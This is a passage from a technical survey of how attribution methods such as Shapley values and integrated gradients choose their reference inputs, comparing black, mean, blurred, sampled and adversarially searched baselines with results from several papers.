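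Choosing a reference value still leaves many possible reference inputs. Two zero bids are no longer a root point of $g$, but every pair of bids with a maximum of 1,000 is. Using (1000, 900) as the reference input gives Shapley values of 100 and 0, while (900, 1000) gives 150 and −50. Letzgus and colleagues suggest averaging the explanations over many root points, which takes more computation, or replacing $g$ with $\max(0, g)$, which keeps the original root point. The replacement works only if the reference value lies between zero and the prediction, and it can introduce its own bias, though they expect it to be smaller.

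Methods such as LRP have no explicit reference input, so they need a different adjustment. Subtracting 1,000 from the output changes only a constant in the last layer and leaves the heatmap essentially the same. Letzgus and colleagues propose training a new network to compute $g$, or rewriting the last layers so that the subtraction affects the explanation.

Turning the problem into a classification of whether the price is above 1,000 doesn't help, because $P$ and $P^2/1000$ cross 1,000 at the same price and so give the same yes-or-no answers. At a price of 1,100, however, $P$ exceeds 1,000 by 100 and $P^2/1000$ exceeds it by 210, and only $P$ gives attributions in real money.

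### Whether the comparison must stay on the data

Even with the neutral output settled, researchers disagree about whether the comparison may use inputs that never occur. Much of this dispute concerns Shapley values, which require the network's output when only a set $S$ of the features is known. There are two common ways to fill in the rest:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

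Interventional Shapley values, on the left, draw the missing features $\bar S$ from the data without regard to the known ones. They may combine one patient's age of three with another patient's weight of 80 kilograms. Conditional Shapley values, on the right, draw the missing features only from values that occur together with the known ones. Sarpong and Commey describe the first as measuring how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline value, and the second as measuring how the expected prediction changes once someone observes the feature.

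A small example shows why the answers differ. Let $f = x_1$, and suppose that $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ and both average zero. At the input (1, 1), the interventional values are 1 and 0, since the function ignores $x_2$. The conditional values are 1/2 and 1/2, since learning either feature reveals the output. Whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, and each comes first in half of the orderings. The function $f = x_2$ has the same conditional values, but its interventional values are 0 and 1.

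*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect in health records from 25,535 people. A linear model was trained to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input to the model and had an interventional value of zero, but its conditional value was nonzero because it is correlated with the features the model did use. The main objection to staying on the data is that it can give credit to features the model does not use. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that using conditional values confuses association with causation.

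The objection applies to averaging over realistic combinations of features, but it still allows a realistic reference in some methods. If a network ignores a feature, the gradient for that feature is zero everywhere, so integrated gradients (IG) gives the feature zero attribution whether or not the reference is realistic.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue the opposite in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Their most direct evidence is an artificial outlier-detection task with 20 features, all noisy copies of a hidden value of 0 or 1. In outliers, the first five features copied the opposite value, so a correct explanation should give those five the largest attributions. Interventional values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while conditional values failed far less often. Interventional values fail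 because splicing features from a 0 example into a 1 example creates new outliers, and the detector's outputs on these distort the explanation. Frye and colleagues knew the exact data distribution in this test. With real data it has to be estimated, which can introduce errors too.

Each side accuses the other of hiding dependence. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it to reduce its direct dependence on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The interventional value for sex fell to zero in the adjusted version, while the conditional values were similar for both versions. Other features can reveal a person's sex, so a network can still treat men and women differently without using the sex column.

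That similarity is also a weakness, because conditional values are identical for any two networks that agree on all the data and so can't show which features a network uses. In another experiment, Frye and colleagues predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. The conditional values for one fixed model closely matched the gains in accuracy from training 1,024 separate models, one for each subset of the ten features. For an accurate model, conditional values therefore mostly show which features predict the outcome in the data.

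Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model or true to the data. For the first case they used a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top ones to their average, up to ten in all. The predicted risk fell much more with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because the interventional value of a feature in a linear model is

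$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its average. That is exactly how much the score changes when the feature moves to its average. The experiment doesn't show that a real applicant could make these changes, or make one without affecting other features.

For the second case, Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep only one of several correlated features. Ranking the genes by conditional value recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by interventional value, because a gene that the lasso dropped could still get credit. But an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, did about as well with interventional values. The elastic net took seconds to fit, whereas preparing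 to compute the conditional values took six hours. A scientist may therefore do better to change the model than to switch to conditional values.

These results suggest different choices for different users. A rejected applicant needs to know which features the bank's model uses, so interventional values are a good start, but any alternative profile suggested to the applicant should be one that a person could really have. An auditor looking for discrimination needs both interventional and conditional values, because a model with an interventional value of zero for sex may still use a proxy, and a large conditional value doesn't prove that the model uses sex. In the earlier example $f = x_1 + 10x_2$, an engineer worried about a faulty sensor needs to know about the weight of 10, but a doctor comparing real patients does not.

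### Whether adversarial patterns are real features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features. These are patterns in real data that predict the class well, but tiny changes can reverse them and people can't make sense of them. If this explanation is right, a speckled heatmap comparing a photograph with its adversarial near-copy may correctly show patterns that the network uses and that distinguish cats from dogs, even though the speckle looks unrelated to the data. The heatmap would still be useless to someone looking for ears and whiskers.

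*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues labelled each adversarial example with the class the attack aimed for, so a picture of a cat could carry the label "dog". Networks trained on these pictures still classified ordinary images well, so the attacks' changes must have contained useful information about the classes.

Researchers dispute how far this explanation applies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in their own right, reasoning that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial examples don't use features of the data but come from blind spots in one particular set of weights. The random starting weights that Melamed and colleagues analysed, which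 training never corrects, could produce such blind spots.

A second network, trained separately on the same data, might help distinguish a pattern that really predicts the class from a blind spot in the first network's weights. A predictive pattern in the near-copy should often affect both networks, but there is no particular reason to expect this of a blind spot. A developer studying the first network's weaknesses could learn something from the near-copy in either case, but it is a bad reference for a user who wants reasons that a person can recognise, even if every speck is a real feature.

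## Using a fixed reference or a sample of real data

A user can choose a reference without a search, such as a black image, the average of the training data, a blurred copy of the input, random noise, or the image that differs most from the input. None of these is constructed from the network's gradients, so the pixel changes don't all push the score in one direction as they do at the nearest root. These references are therefore unlikely to be adversarial, but the network's output for them may not be neutral, and they may not resemble anything in the training data. Tan's maximum-entropy baseline can also serve as a fixed reference for every input, but finding it takes gradient ascent.

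### Black, average, blurred and noisy images

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) discusses most of these options for IG. Each option implies a different definition of a missing feature.

| Reference | Construction | Meaning of "missing" | Neutral output? | Close to the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Set every pixel to black | No light | Not guaranteed | Rarely, for photographs |
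| Mean | Average each feature over the training data | A typical value | Often not, in a nonlinear network | Central, but may match no real example |
| Blur | Average each pixel with its neighbours | No fine detail | Only if the blur hides the object | Depends on the strength of the blur |
| Uniform noise | Draw each value at random from the legal range | Nothing known about the value | Not guaranteed | No |
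| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the input | The exact value is uncertain | Only if the noise is strong | Only if the noise is weak |
| Farthest image | Move each value to the more distant end of its range | The opposite value | Not guaranteed | No |

The output for a black image is easy to check but also easy to misread. Probabilities add up to 100%, so in a network with 1,000 classes, at most nine can have a probability above 10%. Almost any image scores near zero for almost any class. A low goldfinch score for a black image is therefore weak evidence that the network treats black as an absence of information.

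Gaussian noise is centred on the input, so weak noise leaves the output almost unchanged. The earlier linear score had 150,528 weights of +0.01 or −0.01 and an output of 5. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, typically shifts that score by only about 0.4. By completeness, the attributions sum to this shift, so most of the 5 remains unexplained. Stronger noise can hide the object, but the reference then looks like television static.

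A blurred copy keeps the colours and rough layout of the photograph. Sturmfels and colleagues note that using it as the reference favours fine detail. A pixel in a clear sky has nearly the same value as its neighbours, so blurring barely changes it and it gets almost no attribution, even if the network uses the blue of the sky.

The farthest image avoids this by making every pixel differ from the input by at least half the range. A brightness of 0.3 becomes 1, and 0.8 becomes 0. Sturmfels and colleagues object that this image contains a lot of information about the original, so it doesn't represent absence. For example, the outline of a bird could survive, as it does in a photographic negative.

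### Features that match the reference

The factor $x_i - x'_i$ in IG is zero for any feature that matches the reference, so with a black reference, the black parts of a killer whale get zero attribution. Changing the reference to white or another colour only changes which pixels disappear from the heatmap.

For tabular data, Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts a patient's risk partly from blood sugar. An all-zero reference is supposed to mean "no information", but a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal. With that reference, a patient whose level was zero would get an attribution of zero for blood sugar.

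This behaviour is a fault when the reference value carries information. Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge that giving no credit to missing features is central to the idea of a baseline, and in an ordinary image of a handwritten digit, black is a reasonable way to represent absence. But they also describe an altered version of MNIST in which the brightness of a patch in the top left corner encodes the digit $y$ as $255 \times y/9$. Their network relied heavily on the patch. For a 0, the patch is black like the background, so IG with a black reference must give it no credit, even though its blackness identifies the digit.

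Random noise doesn't reliably solve the problem, because some of its pixels will be close to the corresponding input pixels by chance, and those input pixels will then get little attribution.

### Shifting the data by a constant

An all-zero reference has another weakness, because what zero stands for depends on the data's encoding. In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) report Kindermans and colleagues' argument that many attribution methods lack input invariance. Input invariance roughly means that an explanation doesn't change if someone re-encodes the data and adjusts the network so that it still computes the same thing.

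A constant shift is a simple test of this property. Subtract a constant $c$ from every input, and adjust the biases of the first layer so that every neuron receives the same sum as before. The new network $g$ then gives the same output as the old one for every photograph:

$$u = x - c, \qquad g(u) = f(u + c) = f(x)$$

The gradient passes the test because the slopes are the same in both networks. IG with an all-zero reference fails, because zero in the new encoding corresponds to $c$ in the old one. If black was 0 and white was 1, and $c = 1$, the all-zero reference has changed from a black image to a white one.

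For example, let $f = x_2 - x_1$, where the first pixel is black and the second is white, so the input is (0, 1) and the output is 1. With zero as the reference, the black pixel gets 0 and the white pixel gets 1. After the shift, the same picture is (−1, 0), and the output is still 1 with the same weights. Still using zero as the reference, the black pixel now gets 1 and the white pixel gets 0, so all the credit has moved from the white pixel to the black one.

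Gradient times input has the same problem because its implicit reference is also zero. IG passes if the user defines the reference as an image, such as a black one, and shifts it along with the data. The explanation then doesn't depend on the encoding, though this doesn't show that black is a good reference.

Standardising the data is a common case of such a shift, combined with a rescaling. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes the consequences for a network that forecasts the three variables of the Lorenz-63 system a short time ahead. In the original coordinates, the system never visits the all-zero state. Subtracting each variable's mean makes zero the mean state, and the attributions then explain departures from the forecast for that state.

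The paper warns that a mean state may also never occur, which can be a problem for a network trained only on realistic states. The equations of the system show how this can happen:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

Reversing the signs of $x$ and $y$ leaves the equations unchanged, and over a long run the system spends equal time in the two lobes, so both variables average zero. But if $x$ and $y are both exactly zero, they stay zero while $z$ decays towards zero. A state that circles the lobes can therefore pass near the long-run mean but never reach it. The mean is attractive as a reference because it favours neither lobe, but a state at the mean behaves very differently from the states in the data.

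With the mean state as the reference, IG showed little importance near the centre. The gradients were largest there because a small change can send the system into the other lobe, so a forecaster worried about a sudden switch would need the gradients.

A mean works better where people already use it as a standard of comparison. The same paper describes an experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues, whose network predicts the average global temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. When the reference was zero degrees everywhere, IG explained why the prediction was 15.4 °C and not 0 °C, and highlighted broad tropical and subtropical areas. When the reference was the average map for 1850–1880, IG explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and highlighted land and midlatitude oceans. Most people asking about climate change would want the second explanation.

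### Choosing the reference without regard to the output

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, propose dropping the requirement that the reference produce a neutral output. They choose the reference by its input values alone, using an all-zero (black) image by default, and explain the resulting difference in output. Their main example is DETR, a network that finds objects in a photograph and returns a class score and box coordinates for each. DETR still returns scores and boxes for a black image, and Cui and Fan consider it almost impossible to find an input that brings all these outputs to zero.

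This is a good objection to requiring one neutral reference for several outputs, but a less convincing one to neutrality itself, because a user could choose a separate reference for each output. Zero is also an odd neutral value for a coordinate, since it marks the edge of the picture rather than an absence of evidence.

Cui and Fan defend the all-zero default by arguing that people and networks both understand images through pixel values with an implicit baseline of zero. The constant shift is a counterexample, since a network can compute the same outputs from data in which zero represents white. Their proposal also lets users choose any other reference image, but it offers no way to decide which is best.

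They also propose judging explanations by the attribution error, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in output. Because IG satisfies completeness, this gap can be made as small as desired for any reference by using enough points along the path. Both references in the first linear example had zero error, even though their explanations disagreed, and an adversarial near-copy would also pass this test. The attribution error is therefore useful for checking the arithmetic, but not for judging whether a reference is good.

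Cui and Fan describe their experiments on DETR and an image classifier as demonstrations of how to apply the method, and argue that extensive comparisons would waste computing power. Their advice to state which two outputs an explanation compares is sound. The case for ignoring the output when choosing the reference depends mostly on the argument about DETR.

### Averaging over real examples

Instead of inventing a reference, one can compare the input with many real examples and average the results. Erion and colleagues call this method expected gradients. As Sturmfels and colleagues present it, the attribution of feature $i$ is

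$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution that supplies the references, usually the training data. The method draws a random training example $x'$ and a random point on the straight line between $x'$ and the input. It computes the gradient at that point and multiplies it by the difference between the input and $x'$. It repeats this $k$ times and averages the results to estimate the attributions. The exact attributions add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over $D$.

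With a sample of real data as the reference, "missing" means that a feature could have any of the values it takes in the data. Each reference is a real example, so it is close to the data and nobody has tuned it against the network. The references are neutral only as a group. A classifier may be certain that one shows a dog and another shows a car, even though its average output over the sample reflects how common each class is.

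Averaging attributions over several references can give credit to features that would get none from a single reference. Suppose a network takes one pixel as input and outputs 1 for medium grey (a brightness of 0.5) and 0 for black or white. If the data contain equal numbers of black and white pixels, their mean is 0.5, so a grey input gets no attribution when the mean is the reference. Black and white references each give it an attribution of 1, so expected gradients, which averages the two, also gives it 1.

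This works only because the network is nonlinear. For $f = x$, the grey pixel's attribution is +0.5 with the black reference and −0.5 with the white one, so the average is zero. For any linear model, expected gradients gives the same attributions as IG with the mean as the reference, so a feature at its average value still gets zero attribution.

Expected gradients takes more computation than using a single reference, because it has to average gradients over many lines instead of one. The random error of this average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so halving it takes four times as many gradients. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 samples and found that expected gradients converged more slowly than IG with the same number.

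They compared these references on 1,000 photographs that the Inception V4 network classified correctly. For each reference, they ranked the pixels by attribution and replaced the highest-ranked ones with either an average value or a blurred version. If the ranking is good, the score for the correct class should fall quickly. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other references. The blurred reference did just as well when the replacement pixels were also blurred, which suggests that this kind of test can favor references that resemble the replacement.

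In another test, Sturmfels and colleagues replaced a box around each heatmap's centre of mass. All the references performed about equally well, and only slightly better than a random heatmap, perhaps because the main object is usually in the middle of the picture. Every method used 500 samples, although constant references tend to need fewer. The strengths of the blur and the Gaussian noise were somewhat arbitrary. They don't name a best reference, and their results support using real examples but don't show that these are always better.

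The sample also determines which question we answer. For example, explaining a newborn girl's predicted adult height relative to the benchmark for girls requires a sample of girls (Hentschel, 2026, *Canonical Integrated Gradients*). In particle physics, someone explaining why a network flagged a collision as unusual could compare it with a sample of ordinary background collisions. Using the whole training set would mix some unusual collisions into the reference.

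### Using only similar examples

A random photograph differs from the input almost everywhere. When the input shows a bird on grass and the reference shows a car on a road, the grass pixels differ from the reference too, so they can receive some of the credit for the network's output. Yang and colleagues report that expected gradients often overestimates the importance of the background for this reason. They propose comparing the input only with examples that the network treats similarly.

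Local path integration first runs the network on all the training images and records the logits. It groups images with similar logits into a few large clusters, then divides each into smaller clusters and keeps the image nearest the centre of each smaller one. These images serve as references for any input that falls into the same large cluster, and each is weighted by the number of images it represents.

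Yang and colleagues motivate this with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. At (1.5, 1.5), IG from zero attributes 2.5 to $x_1$ and 3.5 to $x_2$. At (4, 4), it attributes 10 and 6. They call this misleading because $x_1$ has three times the weight of $x_2$ at both points. A reference in the same linear region would give attributions in a ratio of 3 to 1 if both features changed by the same amount.

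But the attributions from zero correctly describe what produced the output relative to that reference. On the way from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5), $x_2$ raises the output more than $x_1$ does. With the reference restricted to the same linear region as the input, the attributions instead describe what would make the output higher or lower, as the gradient does. In a deep network, two images with similar logits also needn't lie in the same linear region, so the clusters can only approximate this restriction.

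Yang and colleagues tested the method on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and two networks. The insertion score measures how much of the output the highest-ranked pixels can produce, so higher is better. The deletion score measures how much of the output remains as those pixels are removed, so lower is better.

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
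|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.227 | 0.356 |
| Gradient at the input | 0.418 | 0.487 | 0.204 | 0.175 |
| IG, black reference | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.222 | 0.425 |
| Expected gradients | 0.443 | 0.526 | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Adversarial gradient integration | 0.484 | 0.531 | 0.184 | 0.278 |
| Local path integration | 0.487 | 0.547 | 0.175 | 0.257 |

Local path integration has the best score in three of the four columns. The plain gradient did much better on deletion for ResNet-34, which contradicts Yang and colleagues' claim that local path integration consistently outperforms the alternatives. Its improvement over expected gradients is clear for insertion but tiny for deletion. Both methods used only 20 references, which may have disadvantaged expected gradients, since its scores improved with more samples.

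Adversarial gradient integration attacks the network and uses the resulting adversarial example as its reference. Its insertion score on VGG-16 is almost as high as that of local path integration, so a high insertion score doesn't show that a reference is free of adversarial patterns.

Local references are also less neutral. The method chooses them because their logits resemble those of the input, so the difference in output tends to be smaller. Yang and colleagues used nine clusters for the 1,000 ImageNet classes with VGG-16, so the method may compare a photograph of a terrier mostly with other dogs. The heatmap would then show what distinguishes the terrier from similar animals. That is useful to someone who already knows the picture shows a dog, but it may omit the features that all dogs share.

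### Weighting examples by their output

Hentschel selects examples whose output is close to the neutral output $f_0$, however much or little they resemble the input. Each training example $x_j$ gets a preliminary weight

$$w_j \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{f(x_j) - f_0}{\tau}\right)^2\right)$$

where $\tau$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. An example at a distance of $\tau$ from the neutral output gets 61% of the weight of an exactly neutral one, and an example at a distance of $3\tau$ gets about 1%. Hentschel sets $\tau$ to a low percentile of the distances in the data, such as the fifth. The method then adjusts the weights as little as possible so that the weighted average output is exactly $f_0$, and averages the IG attributions from all the examples with these weights.

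The earlier function $f = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$ shows what the weighting changes. Its average output is 2, but its output at the mean input (0, 0) is 1. The table gives the attributions for that input.

| Reference | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All examples equally | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Examples near the neutral output | −0.56 | −0.44 | −1 |

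The mean input can't explain anything here because it is the input. The other two references both explain why the output is 1 below average, but they divide the difference differently. Examples with an output near 2 tend to have an above-average $x_2$, about 0.44, so part of the shortfall is attributed to $x_2$ being 0. Hentschel regards this as real structure in the function. A user might still find it strange that a feature with an average value accounts for nearly half the shortfall, and the sums don't show which division is better.

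On real data, the methods often gave similar results overall but different results for single predictions. For a network that predicts house prices in Ames, Iowa, the average feature importances from Hentschel's method and expected gradients had a correlation of 0.996, but the most important feature differed for roughly one house in six. The predicted price for the mean input was about 6% below the neutral price. Hentschel's method took 1.5 seconds to explain the predictions for 1,000 houses using 123 references, while expected gradients took 18.7 seconds using 1,000 references. Much of the time saved comes from using fewer references.

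The results for images of digits were similar. The average pixel importances from the mean image, expected gradients and Hentschel's method all had correlations of about 0.99 with one another, but only about 0.75 with those from a black image. Expected gradients and Hentschel's method ranked the same pixel as most important for only 55% of individual images. These comparisons show how much the choice of reference matters, but they don't show that the weighted references are more accurate, because nobody knows the correct attributions.

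Anh (2025) also weights references, using a fitness score, and drops low-scoring ones to save computation. Anh argues from a theoretical analysis that this gives more stable attributions than expected gradients while preserving the basic properties of IG. Stability is useful, but a reference can give stable attributions and still be the wrong comparison, so the definition of fitness matters more than the weighting.

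Hentschel's approach has difficulty with confident classifiers. The digit network's loss on the test images corresponds to a typical probability of about 94% for the correct digit. A neutral prediction would give each digit roughly 10%, and very few real images can come close to this. The weights therefore achieve neutrality mostly by balancing confident predictions for different digits, much as expected gradients does. For such a network, a user who wants a single reference with a neutral output will probably have to construct one.

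## Searching for a neutral input with gradients

One way to construct a neutral reference is to start from the input being explained and follow the network's gradients. Each step makes the small change to the pixels that moves the output fastest towards a chosen target. Adversarial attacks work the same way. A standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), also pulls the image back whenever it leaves a small neighbourhood of the original, so that a person doesn't notice the change.

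All four methods in this section use this approach. They differ mainly in the target of the search, and only FRInGe adds something meant to keep adversarial patterns out of the result.

| Method | Target of the search | Protection against adversarial patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG) | The nearest input with a different predicted class | None |
| Adversarial gradient integration (AGI) | Several other classes, one at a time | None |
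| IG² | The internal activations of a real example from another class | None, apart from the choice of example |
| FRInGe | Equal probability for every class | A penalty on rough changes |

### A point on the nearest boundary

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) deliberately uses an adversarial example as the baseline. Their method, BIG, is ordinary IG starting from the nearest input that the network assigns to a different class. Finding that input exactly is NP-hard for a ReLU network, so they run PGD and two other attack algorithms within a time limit and keep the closest result. This point lies just across the decision boundary, so it is almost the same as the nearest root discussed earlier.

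"Normal" in the title refers to normal vectors, which point at right angles to a surface. A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary whose normal vector is the list of weights, and Wang and colleagues regard this vector as the only faithful explanation of the classification. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of many flat pieces. The gradient at the input may not be normal to any of them, because neurons can switch on or off between the input and the boundary. Gradients collected between the input and a nearby boundary point should describe the pieces closest to the input, whereas IG from a black image also collects gradients from distant regions that may have little to do with the prediction.

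This is a good argument if the goal is to locate the network's boundary. But a normal vector can describe the boundary correctly and still be misleading about the data. For the earlier function $f = x_1 + 10x_2$, the normal vector points along (1, 10), although $x_2$ never varies in the data.

BIG also frees the user from choosing a baseline colour. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the network labels a photograph of a black dog and a white dog "Labrador retriever". IG highlights the black dog if the baseline is white and the white dog if the baseline is black. BIG gives more credit to the black dog, and a separate test with altered images supported this.

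The main experiment used 1,500 ImageNet photographs with boxes drawn around the labelled object. Wang and colleagues compared a standard ResNet50 network with one made robust by adversarial training (explained below). The table shows two of their measures. SmoothGrad, included for comparison, averages the gradients at noisy copies of the input.

| Method | Share of attribution inside the box, standard | Same, robust | Share of attributions in the box that are positive, standard | Same, robust |
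|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| AGI | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| BIG | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The most impressive improvement on the standard network, from 0.51 to 0.87, is weak evidence. The nearest root of a smooth function never gives a negative attribution, so a high share of positive values comes largely from the choice of baseline. The earlier linear score with 150,528 weights would get a perfect 1.00 on this measure, even though its heatmap is the same for every photograph. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that the choice of reference point may explain part of the improvement.

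The share of attribution inside the box is more informative. On the standard network, BIG is only slightly better than IG and slightly worse than SmoothGrad. Boxes are also an imperfect standard. A network may correctly rely on the background, and Wang and colleagues found that many boxes missed relevant objects or were too large.

### Following the attack to several classes

AGI also uses the route that the attack takes. Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, object that IG needs a reference input to anchor its explanations. AGI replaces this choice with a series of attacks:

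1. Pick a class other than the predicted one.
2. Change the input in small steps that make the network favour that class.
3. At each step, multiply the gradient of the explained class's score by the change in each pixel, and add up the results.
4. Repeat for other classes and combine the heatmaps.

The user no longer has to supply a reference, but the attributions still describe the difference between the input and the endpoint of each attack. Combining several classes makes the explanation less dependent on any one of them. For example, a terrier photograph can be compared with endpoints that the network classifies as a cat, a car and a wolf.

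*TF AGI*, an independent implementation, justifies the route on the grounds that a straight line between two images is probably not straight in the network's internal representation, so it may pass through inputs that the network associates with unrelated classes. AGI is supposed to avoid this by following the steepest ascent. However, the steepest direction in pixel space needn't give a straight path inside the network, and Wang and colleagues describe PGD's paths as usually complex and very far from straight. Even a perfectly straight internal path could end at an image with an invisible speckle.

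*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) defends adversarial baselines on different grounds, arguing that a network determines its own adversarial examples, which removes the ambiguity of choosing a baseline for each task. This is partly true. The user no longer has to choose between black, white and blur, but must now choose an attack, a step size and a stopping point. An automatic choice can also be consistently wrong, as with the nearest root of $x_1 + 10x_2$.

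### Imitating a real example

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, give the search a real example to imitate. To explain why a network reads a handwritten digit as a 5, the user might pick a picture of a 6. If $h$ stands for the activations in the network's second-to-last layer, $x$ for the input and $x^r$ for the chosen example, the search looks for a change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|h(x + \delta) - h(x^r)\|^2$$

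The search takes a fixed number of gradient steps, normalising the gradient each time. The final image, called GradCF, is the reference input. IG² then adds up the gradients of the score for the class being explained, along the same path.

Zhuo and Ge want a reference to belong to the other class, lie close to the data, and be related to the explained input. A black image has none of these properties. A random picture of a 6 has the first two, but it may be in a different position or handwriting, which makes many of its pixels differ from the input's for irrelevant reasons. They say that a minimal PGD attack produces an image that is related to the input but usually unrealistic. They argue that GradCF has all three properties.

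The claim that GradCF is close to the data is hard to accept. Zhuo and Ge acknowledge that their optimisation differs from an adversarial attack only in that attacks keep the result close to the input. Removing this limit allows visible changes but doesn't steer the search towards realistic images, and neither does matching the activations of a real example. Inception-v3, the network in their ImageNet experiments, turns 268,203 pixel values into 2,048 activations, so a vast number of images, including meaningless ones, can produce nearly the same activations as a real photograph.

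One of Zhuo and Ge's own experiments points to this problem. They used a network that recognises patterns of failure in wafer maps, which are diagrams of the faulty spots on silicon wafers. They first used the difference between the input and GradCF as the explanation. It highlighted the failure pattern, but also contained a lot of noise in irrelevant places. Multiplying the difference by the gradients of the explained class removed much of this noise from the heatmap, but the reference still contained the irrelevant changes.

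GradCF still seems to be a useful baseline on this dataset, where a normal wafer is an obvious comparison. Agreement with experts' markings of the failure was measured on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a straight path, it was 0.732 for a black baseline, 0.810 for real examples and 0.845 for GradCF. Taking the IG² path to GradCF raised it only to 0.849. With the path from another method, Guided IG, real examples did better than GradCF, at 0.804 against 0.781.

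On ImageNet photographs, IG² scored 0.805 on agreement with human annotations, compared with 0.536 for IG with a black baseline and 0.666 for IG with real examples as baselines. Its insertion score was 0.656, compared with 0.476 and 0.557 for the same two methods. These are large differences, but a method can score well on agreement with human outlines by covering the whole object, even if the network uses only part of it.

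The choice of example still affects the result. Zhuo and Ge compared examples from related classes, to which the network gave a high probability, with examples from unrelated classes. Related classes gave better agreement with the annotations for photographs containing a distracting object, such as the player holding a saxophone (0.905 against 0.864), but unrelated classes did better for objects on plain backgrounds (0.781 against 0.755). IG² therefore explains why the network predicted one class rather than another, and the user has to choose the other class. GradCF isn't neutral in the sense of a tie or a uniform prediction, because the network is supposed to assign it to that other class.

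### Networks trained to resist attacks

The reasons for using a boundary point are much stronger if the network ignores tiny, meaningless changes. Adversarial training aims for this by showing the network attacked versions of its training data. *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training* (2023) writes the objective as

$$\min_W\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\ \ell\big(F(x + \delta, W),\, y\big)$$

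For the current weights $W$, an attack finds the change $\delta$ that most increases the error $\ell$ on an example with the label $y$. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The radius $\varepsilon$ must be small because a large enough change could turn the picture into something else and make the label wrong.

Adversarial training, unlike ordinary training, can correct a weight on a feature that never varies. Take $f = x_1 + 10x_2$ at the input (1, 0), where a positive output is correct, and let the attack change each feature by up to 0.1. Lowering both features by 0.1 reduces the output from 1 to −0.1, which reverses the decision. If the weight on $x_2$ were 0, the same attack would only reduce the output to 0.9. Adversarial training therefore pushes this weight towards zero, which moves the root nearest the input towards (0, 0), the only root on the data.

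*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) proves a more general version of this result for simple models. Training against attacks that can alter each feature by up to $\varepsilon$ tends to reduce the weight of any feature whose signal is small compared with $\varepsilon$. In a one-layer network, features with zero weight get zero attribution from IG, so the heatmap becomes sparser.

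The results for ResNet50 fit this explanation. With adversarial training, the share of BIG's attribution inside the box rose from 0.54 to 0.74, and IG's rose from 0.50 to 0.65. Wang and colleagues also measured the distance between the gradient at the input and the gradient at the nearest boundary point they could find, which fell from 8.48 in the standard network to 0.41 in the robust one. They prove that this distance is small whenever the boundary is close and the gradient changes slowly in between. The distance depends on the gradients' length as well as their direction, so part of the fall could be due to smaller gradients in the robust network.

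Other evidence is less precise. *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (Noack, 2020) notes that the work linking robustness to interpretability has been mostly qualitative. Usually, this means that people looked at heatmaps and judged them clearer, and Wang and colleagues' pictures for the robust network are also evidence of this type.

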